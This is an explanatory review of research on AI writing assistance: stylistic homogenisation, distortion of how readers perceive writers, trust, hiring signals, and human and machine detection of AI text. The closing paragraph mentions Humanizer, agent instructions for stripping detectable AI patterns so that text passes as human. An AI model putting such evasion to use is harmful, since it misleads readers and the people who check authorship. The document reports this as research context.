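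The results are less precise than their p-values suggest, because the similarity tests treat thousands of pairs of texts as independent although 118 people wrote them all. About half of the text in the Indian participants' AI-assisted essays came from the model, so the experiment shows what AI-assisted text looks like but does not test whether the participants would write differently afterwards.

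Second-language writers were already losing their distinctive style before chatbots. Utami and Sasano (2026), in *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, trained classifiers to guess authors' native language from the abstracts of scientific papers. Random guessing among the eight options, which included American and British English, would be right 12.5% of the time. The better classifier was right for 73% of papers on language technology published up to 2015, 65% of those from 2016 to 2022, and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. The fall from 73% to 65% coincided with the arrival of neural machine translation, which made fluent English much easier to produce. The later fall to 63% is small enough to be chance.

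Chinese authors were an exception, as the classifiers still recognised them easily in the latest papers. Utami and Sasano suggest that these authors may use Chinese models, but have no direct evidence. The researchers also inferred native languages from names and workplaces, so some labels will be wrong.

Utami and Sasano then had models rewrite the abstracts. After GPT-4o's revisions, the better classifier recognised only 11% of the oldest British abstracts as British, down from 56%, and it labelled more texts from other groups as American. Utami and Sasano call such results an upper bound, since real authors don't run every abstract through one model. The shift may not be toward American English. In the recent papers, European authors used "a" and "the" less often, closer to the lower rate of East Asian authors, which Utami and Sasano interpret as a move toward a neutral style that models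 tend to produce.

### What a text reveals about its writer

Psychologists use writing to study personality and mental health, and homogenisation could remove the clues they rely on. Sourati and colleagues tested this with texts by people whose traits they knew. The texts were speeches by members of the US Congress, student essays with personality scores, Facebook posts by people who had answered a questionnaire on moral values, and reactions to news stories by people who had taken an empathy test. The researchers trained classifiers to predict the traits from the original texts, then ran the classifiers on versions rewritten by language models.

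They scored the classifiers by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines how many members of a group a classifier finds with how often its guesses are right. Rewriting lowered the score by about 0.06 on average. For party affiliation it fell from 0.66 to 0.59, where guessing gives 0.49. For age group it fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 for guessing. Rewriting also made the classifiers more likely to mistake writers for older people, men, Democrats, or people with stronger moral concerns and less empathy.

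Part of this loss may come from the study's design. A classifier trained on original texts would do worse on any text in an unfamiliar style, even if the clues were still there in another form. The speeches also go back to the 1870s, and Congress had no women until 1917, so a classifier may have recognised some of the men by their old-fashioned English, which a model would modernise.

The third study checks known links between words and traits without using the classifiers. In the original speeches, women used more words for negative emotions than men, by 0.25 standard deviations. Rewriting cut the gap to 0.09. The correlation between neuroticism and negative words stayed about the same, at 0.19 before and 0.20 after. Some of the links that Sourati and colleagues count as lost hardly changed. The correlation between extraversion and pronouns fell from 0.064 to 0.055, which made it statistically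 insignificant.

Losing such clues isn't always harmful. An employer or a government can also use them to profile people, and Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that surveillance and discrimination could decrease if the clues disappeared.

### Whether the meaning survives

Sourati and colleagues found that rewriting preserved the content, since the similarity between a text and its rewritten version was above 0.95 in 87% of cases. But changing one sentence can reverse a text's conclusion while barely changing such a score.

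To look for changes of this kind, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (*How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, 2026) asked 100 native English speakers in the United States to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o-mini. Of these, 27 had the model write a large part of the essay. The other 28 had it write little or none of the text, and typically asked it for information or advice. Twelve people refused to have it write any of their essay.

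The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher, in relative terms, among heavy users than in the control group of 45 people who wrote without a model. Light users' essays resembled those of the control group. Heavy users felt that their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, yet they were as satisfied with them as the control group was with theirs.

The researchers randomised access to the model but not how much people used it. People with no firm opinion about money may be more willing to let a chatbot write the essay, so some of the neutrality may have come from the writers rather than the model. GPT-4o also judged which side each essay took.

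In a second test, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, each with an expert's feedback and the student's own revision. They had three models revise the original drafts. The students made small changes in many directions, while the models made larger changes that all moved the essays in the same direction. When asked for general revisions, the models cut pronouns by 40–60% and increased adjectives by 57–90%.

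Even grammar edits could change a claim. One student wrote that America was perhaps not ready for self-driving cars, since the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku changed this to say that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits, so the reason contradicted the conclusion.

The instructions explain some of the changes. The prompt for the "minimal" edit was to rewrite the essay at a similar length, which is not a minimal edit. In many runs the models were also given feedback in which the expert requested changes to claims and evidence. On one measure, grammar edits changed an essay's meaning about three times as much with the feedback as without it. The experiment shows that a model asked to fix grammar sometimes alters the argument, but a request for grammar fixes alone changes the meaning much less than the headline finding suggests.

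Abdulhai and colleagues examined reviews for ICLR 2026, a leading machine learning conference, where Pangram classified 21% of the reviews as AI-generated. They chose about 9,000 papers that each had one human review and one AI-generated review, so differences in paper quality can't explain the results. They write in their abstract that the AI-generated reviews gave scores a full point higher, but the averages they report are 4.43 and 4.13, a gap of 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 10.

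AI-generated reviews also emphasized different criteria. They were 136% more likely than human reviews to comment on reproducibility and 84% more likely to comment on scalability, while human reviewers more often discussed clarity and relevance. If thousands of reviewers rely on a few models, they may overlook the same faults, which would matter more to science than a shared preference for words like "crucial".

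### The case for more uniform prose

Uniformity has long been one of the aims of scientific editing. Journals have house styles and copy editors, and authors follow fixed formats so that readers can find what they need quickly. Sanger and Maurer found that journal abstracts in civil engineering have had slightly less varied wording than conference abstracts throughout the past 25 years, possibly because journals edit them more. In *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025), Sourati and two colleagues accept that too much variety makes it harder to communicate and coordinate, and that a standard language can reduce bias against people who speak other dialects.

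The benefit is largest for people who write in a second language. In Agarwal and colleagues' experiment, Indian participants finished their texts 35% faster with suggestions, in 180 seconds on average instead of 278, and Americans finished 30% faster. Holzwarth and colleagues estimate that biomedical authors outside the mainly English-speaking countries use models about twice as often as those within them. For a biologist in Seoul, losing a trace of Korean from an abstract may matter little if reviewers stop complaining about the English.

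The same help can raise the standard expected of everyone else. Kosch and colleagues point out that changing expectations of academic prose hurt newcomers and second-language authors most. If reviewers come to expect the polish of AI-edited prose, authors who can't or won't use AI will look careless.

A uniform style can help readers of a methods section find what the researchers did, but a personal essay or a description of Diwali loses much more when its details become generic. The results for light users in the study by Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that people can ask a model for facts or criticism and still sound like themselves, although these users had chosen to work that way.

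## How readers judge AI-assisted text when they suspect nothing

When readers know that a chatbot helped with a text, their judgement mixes their opinion of the writing with their opinion of people who use chatbots. Blind evaluation, in which nobody tells readers who or what wrote a text, removes the second. In an invented example, readers give a human paragraph 60 points out of 100. They give an AI-polished version 70 when they don't know its source and 55 when it is labelled as AI-assisted. The polish added 10 points and the label took away 15. Researchers who compared only the labelled version with the human paragraph would find a loss of 5 points and might blame the writing.

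A blind comparison measures the effect of style alone only if the content stays the same, because AI drafting affects a text's facts and arguments as well as its style. Readers may also guess that AI was involved, especially if the researchers ask them about it, so the best test of unsuspecting readers hides the source and never mentions AI.

### Opinions on British politics

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) ran such a test in *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions*. They gave 1,501 people in the UK three political propositions each, for example that the country should make COVID-19 vaccination mandatory. These writers rated their agreement with each proposition from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek V3 or ChatGPT-4o then wrote a paragraph for them. The model was given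 only the rating, only the reasons, or the writer's own paragraph to rewrite or improve. The writers could edit the result until it reflected their opinion.

Another 10,017 people, who were told nothing about AI, then rated ten paragraphs each. They gave each paragraph 29 ratings, ranging from the clarity of the text to the writer's personality and income. On 100-point scales, they rated AI-assisted paragraphs 23.4 points more informative than the writers' own. They also rated the writers of the AI-assisted paragraphs 7.8 points more confident and 4.5 points more extreme.

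Readers also thought AI-assisted writers were more privileged. The odds that readers placed a writer in a higher education bracket were 5.3 times as high when the writer used AI, and the odds that they took the writer for a native English speaker were 4.1 times as high. Odds ratios can sound larger than the change in percentages. For example, if readers took 80% of unaided writers for native speakers, odds of 4 to 1, a ratio of 4.1 would raise the figure to about 94%.

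Some of these effects come from content. A model given only a number had to supply every argument itself, which probably explains much of the gain in informativeness. The human paragraphs came from paid participants writing about randomly chosen topics, and people who cared about the subject might have written better ones. The results don't depend on reader fatigue, since the effects had the same direction when the researchers used only the first paragraph each person rated.

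Röttger and colleagues call the changes distortions because they made readers' impressions of the writers less accurate. The researchers asked writers and readers the same questions about the writers, and readers' answers were further from the writers' own when AI had helped with the text.

The shift toward extremes seems to contradict Abdulhai and colleagues, who found that people who relied heavily on a chatbot more often wrote essays that took no side. The difference probably comes from the tasks. Abdulhai's participants used the chatbot however they liked, but in the British study the model always received the writer's position and wrote a paragraph expressing it.

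### Writers object but choose the AI text

Writers preferred the AI text in 63% of cases and edited it in only 23%. Yet many disliked how it changed their image. When Röttger and colleagues asked about each distortion, writers were happiest with seeming clearer and more relevant, and least happy with seeming more extreme and less open to changing their minds.

Perhaps the writers accepted the AI text because they didn't notice these distortions. To test this, the researchers repeated the task with 669 new writers and showed most of them a warning, which they had to acknowledge before editing and again before choosing. One version named only the two least welcome distortions. The warned writers still preferred the AI text. They had little at stake, though, and might read more carefully before sending a letter to a newspaper under their own name.

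The researchers then tried to change the models' output. Adding 113 words to the prompt, which explained the problem and asked the model not to distort the writer's stance, had no statistically clear effect. A second method had the model write several candidate paragraphs and used two reward models to choose among them. One reward model predicted the stance, from 0 to 100, that readers would see in a candidate (s). The other predicted, from the writer's list of reasons, the stance they would see in the writer's own paragraph (t). Since 50 is neutral, the difference in extremity is

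gap = |s − 50| − |t − 50|

The system multiplied the gap by 0.688 if the candidate was more extreme and by 0.448 if it was more moderate, then chose the candidate with the smallest result. The weights reflect how many writers objected to seeming more extreme and how many to seeming more moderate. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would read as a 70, and the candidates as 85, 74 and 65. Their penalties are 10.3, 2.8 and 2.2, so the system picks the 65. The formula ignores which side a paragraph takes, so a candidate at 30 would have no penalty because it is as far from 50 as the writer's 70, but a model that works from the writer's reasons will seldom argue the opposite side.

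In a test with 769 new writers, this selection cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4. The 7.4 is higher than the earlier 4.5 because the models worked only from lists of reasons, the kind of input that had produced the strongest effect. But the selection also reduced how often writers strictly preferred the AI text to their own, from 58.9% of cases to 48.8%.

The selection also removed some of what writers liked. The gains in apparent confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27%, and the gain in apparent knowledge shrank by 17%. Writers who seem more extreme to readers also tend to seem more confident (a correlation of 0.60) and clearer (0.52). The researchers conclude that developers have little incentive to build less distorting assistants as long as users prefer the distorting ones.

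### Trust and persuasion

Ratings on a scale cost readers nothing, so Röttger and colleagues also measured trust with money. In a trust game, 802 new readers saw four paragraphs each and received 20p per paragraph. They could keep the money or send some of it to the author, whom the researchers described as another participant. The author would receive three times the amount sent and could return as much or as little as they liked. Sending more money therefore makes sense only for a reader who expects the author to be fair. (No authors actually took part at this stage, and the researchers paid every reader back one and a half times what they had sent.)

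In a persuasion test, another 7,996 readers rated their agreement with a proposition before and after reading a paragraph about it, and the researchers measured how far their views moved toward the paragraph's position.

Both tests used 400 pairs of paragraphs from the first study, each with a writer's own paragraph and the AI-assisted one. Half were the pairs whose two paragraphs readers had rated most differently across the 20 scales from 0 to 100, and half were the pairs they had rated most similarly. The table shows the advantage of the AI-assisted paragraphs over the human ones.

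| Pairs | Extra money sent to the writer | Extra shift in readers' views (100-point scale) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | +1.56p | +1.41 |
| Low distortion | +0.58p | no significant difference |
| High distortion | +2.49p | +2.87 |

The advantage grew with the distortion in both tests. Röttger and colleagues suggest that the effects come from distortion rather than from AI assistance itself. The evidence for this is weaker than for the overall effects, because they selected the pairs by their ratings and did not vary the distortion at random. A large difference in ratings may mean that the model wrote an unusually good paragraph or that the person wrote an unusually poor one, and either would make readers trust the AI-assisted version more. The researchers also removed pairs in which the writer preferred their own text, so the estimates apply to AI text that a writer would be willing to use.

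All the participants lived in the UK, and the paragraphs were about politics, where readers pay close attention to which side a writer is on. The distortions might differ in a condolence letter or a business report. The models date from 2025, and later ones have different habits, but the consistency across three companies' models suggests that the general effect will last. Readers who know or suspect that AI was involved are a separate case, and disclosure often lowers trust.

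### Blind ratings of scientific prose

Scientists reading work in their own field may notice when smooth wording hides a weak claim. For *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, Miletić and Falk (2026) had GPT-3.5 improve passages from language technology papers written before ChatGPT, using prompts that their colleagues and students said they used. Twenty researchers in the field then compared 200 pairs of original and revised passages, with two judging each pair.

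On a scale from −2 to 2, where 0 means no preference, readers favoured the improved passages by 0.44 for clarity and 0.25 for excitement. The preference was only 0.12 for authenticity, meaning how genuine the author seemed, and 0.08 for trustworthiness, which could be chance (p = 0.054). Readers differed a lot on these last two qualities, and some clearly favoured the human versions.

In this study the model revised finished passages, so the content changed less than in the political study. This may be why readers found the text clearer without trusting it much more, though the study is too small to establish that. Miletić and Falk also chose pairs whose versions differed strongly and removed those with obvious AI artefacts, which probably raised the ratings of the improved passages. Most of the five participants interviewed said they had tried to guess which passage was the model's. They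 were generally negative about AI writing, although the study's overall ratings favoured it.

In *LLM or Human?*, Akpinar, Avula and colleagues (2026) showed 69 people with a background in machine learning three versions of the same abstract: the original, one edited by a small Llama model, and one the model wrote from the full paper. The half of the participants who weren't told which version was which had no significant preference. The other half chose the edited version 55% of the time, which accounts for its overall lead of 45%, against 27–28% for each of the others.

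The other participants are also poor stand-ins for unsuspecting readers, because the researchers had asked them to judge how likely AI was to have helped with each abstract. They often looked for signs of AI, such as awkward phrases, when explaining their choices. With only 33 people in this group, the study could also have missed a modest preference.

Evidence from medicine is more favourable to the models. Cochrane, which reviews medical research, publishes summaries of its reviews for the general public. In the blinded trial *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews*, Cochrane editors and laypeople rated the model's summaries as at least as informative as the human ones and easier to read. They judged two-thirds of the model's summaries acceptable for publication with the review, compared with one-third of the human ones. *Benchmarking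 Large Language Models for Scientific Writing* also reports higher scores for AI-generated abstracts on clarity, structure and language, but no meaningful difference in accuracy. The most consistent finding is that AI-assisted scientific text is easier to read, but there is little evidence that specialists trust it more.

### Good prose as a sign of skill

Readers often treat good writing as evidence of qualities such as knowledge or care. In 1973, the economist Michael Spence explained that a signal like this separates able people from less able ones if the able ones can produce it more easily. A carefully tailored job application takes time and understanding, so employers could reasonably prefer the people who sent one. If everyone can send one in seconds with a chatbot, employers learn much less from it.

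*Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied applications on Freelancer.com, where people bid between $30 and $250 for short coding jobs. Before language models became common, an application one standard deviation better tailored to the job improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26. Better-tailored applications also predicted that the worker would complete the job. After language models spread, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted completion.

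Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which written applications carry no information. In that market, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. This is an extreme case, since real applications probably still carry some information.

Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the same site after it introduced its own AI tool for writing cover letters in April 2023. Employers couldn't see who had used it. The correlation between how well a letter matched the job and whether the employer contacted the worker fell by 52%. This correlation also fell for letters written without the tool, so workers who tailored their own letters lost some of the benefit too. Employers relied more on workers' reputation scores, whose correlation with being contacted rose by 22%. That favours established workers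 over newcomers. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring or wages, but followed the market for only about five months after the launch.

AI makes a signal less informative when it helps weaker candidates about as much as stronger ones, or somewhat more. In Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and Wright's *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (2026), 343 people wrote job applications or business pitches, first alone and then with access to ChatGPT. Each wrote about a field they had worked in and one they had not. Evaluators then estimated how likely each writer was to have experience in the field.

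With ChatGPT, the pitches received slightly higher ratings and became more alike, and the evaluators' errors rose by 4–9% on most measures. The rise in the plain average error was small enough to be due to chance. Among writers from countries where English is not a main language, ChatGPT helped those with real experience more than those without it, and there is some evidence that evaluators judged this group more accurately as a result.

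The evaluators in this experiment knew which writers had access to ChatGPT. They rated those writers' pitches higher but, because they discounted the polish, did not think the writers were more likely to be experts. The readers in the British study did not suspect AI use and took AI-assisted writers for better-educated people.

In science, polished prose may have become a bad sign. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, analysed 2.1 million preprints from 2018 to June 2024. They measured the complexity of the writing by sentence and word length, and estimated from the wording of each abstract whether a model had helped. More complex writing went with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed journal or conference for papers without signs of AI, but a lower chance for AI-assisted papers. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions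 to a machine learning conference showed the same reversal.

Kusumegi and colleagues think this confirms that complex AI-generated language often disguises weak research. That is plausible, but the study can't establish the cause. Authors with weaker results may rely more on models, and some reviewers may have recognised the style and marked papers down for it. The method also misses authors who edit a model's text heavily, who may be the most careful.

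Kusumegi and colleagues warn that editors who can no longer use prose as a quick sign of quality may rely more on an author's reputation or institution. This would hurt many of the people whom AI editing helps most, such as little-known researchers who write in a second language. They could submit papers in fluent English, but editors would give that fluency little weight.

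## Whether readers can recognise machine style

Readers can discount AI-assisted prose only if they notice it, and most have only the text to judge by. A cue is a feature that readers take as a sign of AI authorship, such as an em dash or a word that chatbots often use. Readers who rely on cues can miss text that a model wrote or wrongly accuse a person of using AI.

A reader who calls every text AI-written catches all the AI texts but also wrongly flags all the human ones. If half the texts come from a model, that reader is right 50% of the time, no better than someone flipping a coin. Researchers therefore report both the share of AI texts that readers catch and the share of human texts they wrongly flag.

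### Misleading cues

Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022), in *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, tested ordinary readers before ChatGPT's release. In six experiments, 4,600 participants read self-descriptions of the kind found on job, dating and home-rental sites. People had written some of them, and language models had written the rest. In the three main experiments, participants correctly identified the source 50–52% of the time. Paying them for correct answers didn't improve their accuracy, and neither did telling them after each answer whether they were right.

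The participants agreed with one another more often than they would have by chance because they shared the same mistaken ideas. Grammatical errors made them 5% more likely to call a profile AI-generated, although profiles with errors were 15% less likely to be AI-generated. They took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of a machine, but these were more typical of people. They also trusted profiles that mentioned family or used "I", which were no more likely than the others to be written by a human.

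Some of the participants' cues were sound, since nonsensical or repetitive profiles were more likely to come from a model. Jakesch and colleagues had a separate group mark such profiles without asking them who had written each one. Classifying a profile as AI-generated when at least a third of its raters had marked it gave the right answer 58.8% of the time. The profiles therefore contained some usable evidence, but the participants' other cues cancelled it out.

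The researchers also trained software to predict which profiles readers would take for human, and used it to select AI-generated profiles. New participants judged the selected profiles to be human 65.7% of the time, compared with 51.7% for profiles written by people. The models were old and the texts short, but the result shows that anyone who knows which cues readers trust can exploit them.

### Readers who write with chatbots

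Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, found readers who are much better at recognising AI writing. They collected 150 articles from American publications such as the New York Times and had GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-pro write another 150 with the same titles and subtitles. In two of the five batches, they tried to disguise the AI articles, by paraphrasing them in one batch and by telling the model which habits to avoid in the other.

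Four annotators who never used chatbots, or used them only for other tasks, read the first batch of articles. They caught 56.7% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged about 52% of the human ones, which is close to chance, yet their average confidence was 4.03 out of 5. Five others, who often used chatbots to write or edit, caught 92.7% and wrongly flagged 3–4%. These five read all 300 articles, and their majority vote was correct on 299.

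Each of the five readers was less reliable alone than when they voted together. One caught only 17% of the undisguised o1-pro articles and none of the disguised ones, because they took contractions and slang as signs of a human writer. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the Claude batch. Voting removed most of these errors because the five looked for different things. One had noticed that chatbots often name invented people Emily or Sarah, and at least one of those names appeared in 63% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Another checked whether the quotations sounded like speech.

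The human articles all came from professional publications, so the study provides little evidence about student essays or second-language English. The majority vote wrongly flagged none of the human articles, but with only 150 of them, the true rate of false flags could still be as high as about 2%. A 2% rate would mean 200 false accusations at a university that marks 10,000 honest essays.

### Later tests

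Expertise in a subject doesn't seem to make up for a lack of experience with chatbots. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of studies on recognising AI writing, includes one in which 63 university lecturers read academic excerpts in the style of German theses. They recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones, so they would have wrongly accused more than a third of the human writers of using AI. In another study, eight spine surgeons could not tell AI-generated personal statements from real ones.

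Desai and colleagues also tested current models as detectors. Given one text at a time and no tools, Gemini 4 Carbon identified 97% of the fully AI-written texts and wrongly flagged one of 9,687 human-written English texts. In 2024, GPT-4o correctly identified whether a person or a model had written the prose only 55% of the time. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, even the best model recognised the AI prose in only 81% of cases.

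These results show that recent AI prose still differs from human prose, but not that people can tell the difference. Russell's annotators were familiar with the chatbots of 2024, and the words those chatbots overused have become less common.

### Cues that contradict each other

*Contextuality and Contradictions* (Morgenstern, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2026) examines what people cite as evidence of AI writing in everyday settings, rather than in experiments that ask them to look for it. It draws on 74 survey responses from high school students and undergraduates in Vermont, some of whom answered twice, and on 11,882 tags that English Wikipedia editors had placed on pages they believed contained AI-generated text. About half of the tags included a reason.

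More than 90% of the survey respondents thought they could at least sometimes tell when AI had written something, but they disagreed about the signs.

| A sign of AI to some | A sign of AI to others |
| --- | --- |
| "flowery language" | "bland" |
| "errors in grammar" | "lack of grammatical and syntactical errors" |
| "overly friendly" | "very formal style of writing" |
| "super neutral" (students) | "promotional tone" (Wikipedia editors) |

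Morgenstern and colleagues use context to explain many of the contradictions in how people describe AI writing. People often called a text "too" detailed or "overly" formal, meaning for its setting. A reply that takes no side seems odd among friends, as does enthusiasm in an encyclopedia article. Students and editors could therefore both be right, since a chatbot can be too neutral in a conversation and too promotional in an article. Context can't explain every contradiction, though. One student described AI writing as both full of "short punchy sentences" and lacking concision.

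The researchers didn't check whether the suspected texts were AI-generated, so their study shows what people rely on to judge a text but not how often they are right. It also shows that an accusation of using AI may have little to do with the text. The survey included an exchange in which one person says that cutting off contact without explanation is never acceptable. Another replies that it depends on the situation, and the first answers, "this feels very chatgpt". Some students pointed to the dashes in the reply. Others thought the remark was a way to shut the other person down, and one wrote that it attacked "the speaker not their argument".

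### Wikipedia's list of signs

English Wikipedia has barred editors from using language models to generate or rewrite articles since March 2026, with exceptions such as copyediting one's own text. Editors who look for violations can use Wikipedia's *Signs of AI writing*, a guide by the volunteer group WikiProject AI Cleanup, with examples from the site. Editors' stated reasons for tagging pages include inflated claims of importance, vague attributions, stock phrases such as "stands as a testament", and references to sources that don't exist.

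The guide is advice rather than official policy, and it notes that many of the signs also appear in editorials, blogs and fan fiction. Models learned to write from people, including Wikipedia's editors. The version quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) adds that the list doesn't ban any word or punctuation mark, and that the punctuation and formatting signs may not apply outside Wikipedia. According to The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors*, the guide recommends looking for a combination of signs and warns against relying on automated detectors alone.

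An unfilled placeholder or a sentence in which the chatbot addresses its user is close to proof that someone pasted in a model's answer. Inflated wording is much weaker evidence, because people have always written that way.

Editors have also changed how they justify their tags. In December 2025, about 80% of the stated reasons named a feature of the text. By September 2026 fewer than 20% did, and more than 80% pointed to an outside authority, usually the project's noticeboard, where editors report suspected cases. This may be efficient, since one discussion of a prolific offender can cover dozens of pages, but the page's author and anyone checking the tag no longer learn from it what looked suspicious. Three editors placed 70% of the tags.

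### What a single cue is worth

How much a cue reveals depends on three numbers: the share of texts that are AI-written (a), the share of AI texts that contain the cue (c), and the share of human texts that contain it (h). The probability that a text with the cue is AI-written is

P = (a × c) ÷ (a × c + (1 − a) × h)

In this invented example, models wrote 30% of a collection of texts, and a cue appears in 40% of the AI texts and 5% of the human texts. The table applies these rates to 1,000 texts and shows how the result changes if people adopt the cue and it appears in 20% of human texts.

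| | Human use 5% | Human use 20% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI texts with the cue | 120 | 120 |
| Human texts with the cue | 35 | 140 |
| Probability that a text with the cue is AI-written | 77% | 46% |

If 5% of human writers use the cue, a reader who accuses the author of every text containing it wrongly accuses 35 people. If 20% use it, the same reader wrongly accuses 140 and would be right more often by guessing that a text with the cue is human. In both cases the reader also misses the 180 AI texts that lack the cue. The accusations become less reliable only because more people use the cue, since the models have not changed.

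Researchers have so far measured much less uptake than this. At its peak, "delve" appeared in 44% more science and technology podcasts than expected. The same rise would take human use of a cue from 5% to 7.2%, and the probability that a text containing it is machine-written from 77% to 70%. Cues that were always common in human writing are a bigger problem.

The share of AI-written texts matters as much as the cue. If models wrote only 10% of the collection, about the share of web pages that Bestvater and colleagues' detector flagged, a text with the cue would have a 47% probability of being AI-written, even if humans used the cue in only 5% of their texts.

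The same formula supports Wikipedia's advice to look for several signs. If a text contains two cues with the original rates, and the cues occur independently, the probability that a machine wrote it rises from 77% to 96%. If the human rate for each cue is 20%, the probability is 63%. Real cues aren't independent, because someone who likes formal prose tends to use several. A second cue therefore adds less than this calculation suggests.

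### The em dash

The em dash, a long dash that sets off part of a sentence, is probably the most disputed cue. Its use in English literature peaked in the nineteenth century, and one theory is that models picked it up from digitised books of that period. Standard keyboards have no em dash key. *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) points out that a person usually needs a shortcut or an autocorrect rule to type one, while a model produces it as easily as a comma. This gives reason to expect em dashes to be rarer in everyday human writing than in chatbot output. The study reports that they became more common in press releases from the US Congress between 2021 and 2025.

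The frequency of em dashes does not reliably distinguish practised writers from AI models. *The Last Fingerprint* counted em dashes in eight published essays by people and in essays by twelve models. The human essays averaged 3.23 per 1,000 words but ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so at least one human writer used them more often than any model tested. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 used 10.62 and Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09, while the newer GPT-5.4 used 1.43. Meta's Llama models used none, so a reader who relied on em dashes would have missed every Llama essay.

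What dashes suggest about authorship has also changed. In Russell and colleagues' study, published in January 2025, the experienced annotators took dashes as a sign of a human writer, but the Vermont students surveyed in 2026 took them as a sign of AI. By then, the newest models were using fewer dashes. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra use them so rarely that a dash is evidence that a person, rather than one of these models, wrote the text.

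The em dash may still be a useful sign of AI writing in fields whose authors seldom used it. In *em—ergence of the em—dash*, Czuma (2026) studied 69,632 papers from medRxiv, a site where health researchers post papers before peer review. Before ChatGPT's release, 4.2% of the discussion sections contained an em dash. The share was about the same in 2023, but it rose to 8.0% in 2024 and 20.3% in 2025. It barely changed in the acknowledgements, which authors have little reason to polish with a chatbot. Of the 2025 papers whose authors declared that they had used AI, 32.1% had an em dash in the discussion, compared with 19.9% of the rest.

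Czuma warns that these figures can't be used to tell whether a model helped with any particular paper. A rough calculation suggests why. Suppose that 32.1% of all AI-assisted papers contain an em dash and that unassisted authors still use it in 4.2% of theirs. For the overall rate to be 20.3%, 58% of the papers must be AI-assisted, and a paper with an em dash then has a 91% probability of being AI-assisted. If unassisted authors have started using it more, in 12% of their papers, the probability falls to 65%. It is impossible to tell from the data which is closer to the truth, because many authors who used AI did not declare it. AI-assisted papers also include those where a model may only have translated a paragraph or tidied the grammar.

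### Who is wrongly accused

False accusations are hard to count, because a person can seldom prove that no model was involved. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), a study of Amazon reviews in which readers say they suspect a book was written by AI, does not establish whether the reviewers recognised AI text or misjudged human authors. In May 2026, critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. The magazine Granta, which had published the story, asked Claude whether AI had written it, and many people mocked Granta for this. The author was eventually cleared of misconduct. Desai and colleagues think Granta asked only a few months too early, since frontier models can now answer the question well.

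The clearest evidence of unequal treatment comes from detection software and concerns second-language writers. Morgenstern and colleagues describe a 2023 test by Weber-Wulff and colleagues, in which 14 detectors correctly classified 96% of human-written texts, but 76% of texts that people had written in another language and a program had translated into English. The flags had some basis, because a program produced the English wording, but people had written the original texts. Morgenstern and colleagues also cite a 2023 paper by Weixin Liang's group, which found that detectors were biased against people who write in English as a second language. Today's detectors are much better, which may have reduced the problem.

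Human readers could easily make a similar mistake. Jakesch's participants took grammatical errors as a sign of AI, while some of the Vermont students took the absence of errors as one. Readers could therefore suspect a second-language writer of using AI whether the text contains errors or has been corrected. The inexperienced annotators in Russell and colleagues' study treated any "fancy" word and any neutral tone as signs of a machine. Many people learn to write English in that formal register, as Nigerians pointed out in the dispute over "delve".

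Vocabulary cues don't always count against second-language writers. In 2022, when few authors could have used a chatbot, Holzwarth and colleagues' marker words were already more common in papers from mainly English-speaking countries than in others. A reader who looked only for those words would have wrongly suspected native speakers more often. Vocabulary can mislead experienced readers too. When Russell's experts wrongly flagged a human article, 31% of their explanations mentioned vocabulary, typically because the author had used a word like "crucial".

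### How writers avoid suspicion

In *Can Humans Detect AI?*, Tabach (2026) tested whether writers change what they do when they expect an AI detector to check their text. Twenty-one people used a chatbot to write short opinion pieces for and against remote work, and twelve of them saw a notice that an AI detection tool would analyse their text. The warned writers spent about two minutes longer on each piece and exchanged more messages with the chatbot, but most people in both groups submitted something close to a copy of one of its answers.

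Tabach then showed 251 judges pairs of pieces, one by a warned writer and one by an unwarned writer, and asked which one a human had written. The judges didn't know that both writers had had access to a chatbot. They picked the warned writer's piece in 54.13% of 1,999 pairs. Tabach reports that chance would very rarely produce such a result (p = 0.0002), but the calculation treats the judgements as independent when they all concern the same 41 texts.

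One warned writer never used the chatbot, and judges picked that person's two pieces in 75% of the pairs that included them. Without those pieces, the figure for warned writers falls to about 52.1%, which is within the range of chance (p is about 0.07 even if the judgements were independent). The experiment is therefore weak evidence that a warning makes AI-assisted text seem more human. It is also slight evidence that ordinary readers can recognise unaided writing when they see it beside a chatbot's, but that evidence comes from one writer.

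Outside experiments, some writers give up their own habits. Morgenstern and colleagues write that they became "hyper-aware" of every em dash, every list of three and every use of "highlight" as a verb while preparing their paper. They fear that people will feel free to use less and less of the language. Writers who do use AI can avoid the same signs with less effort. Humanizer, a set of instructions for AI agents, turns Wikipedia's guide into a numbered list of patterns to remove from a text. More than 63,400 users of the software site GitHub had starred it by November 2026.

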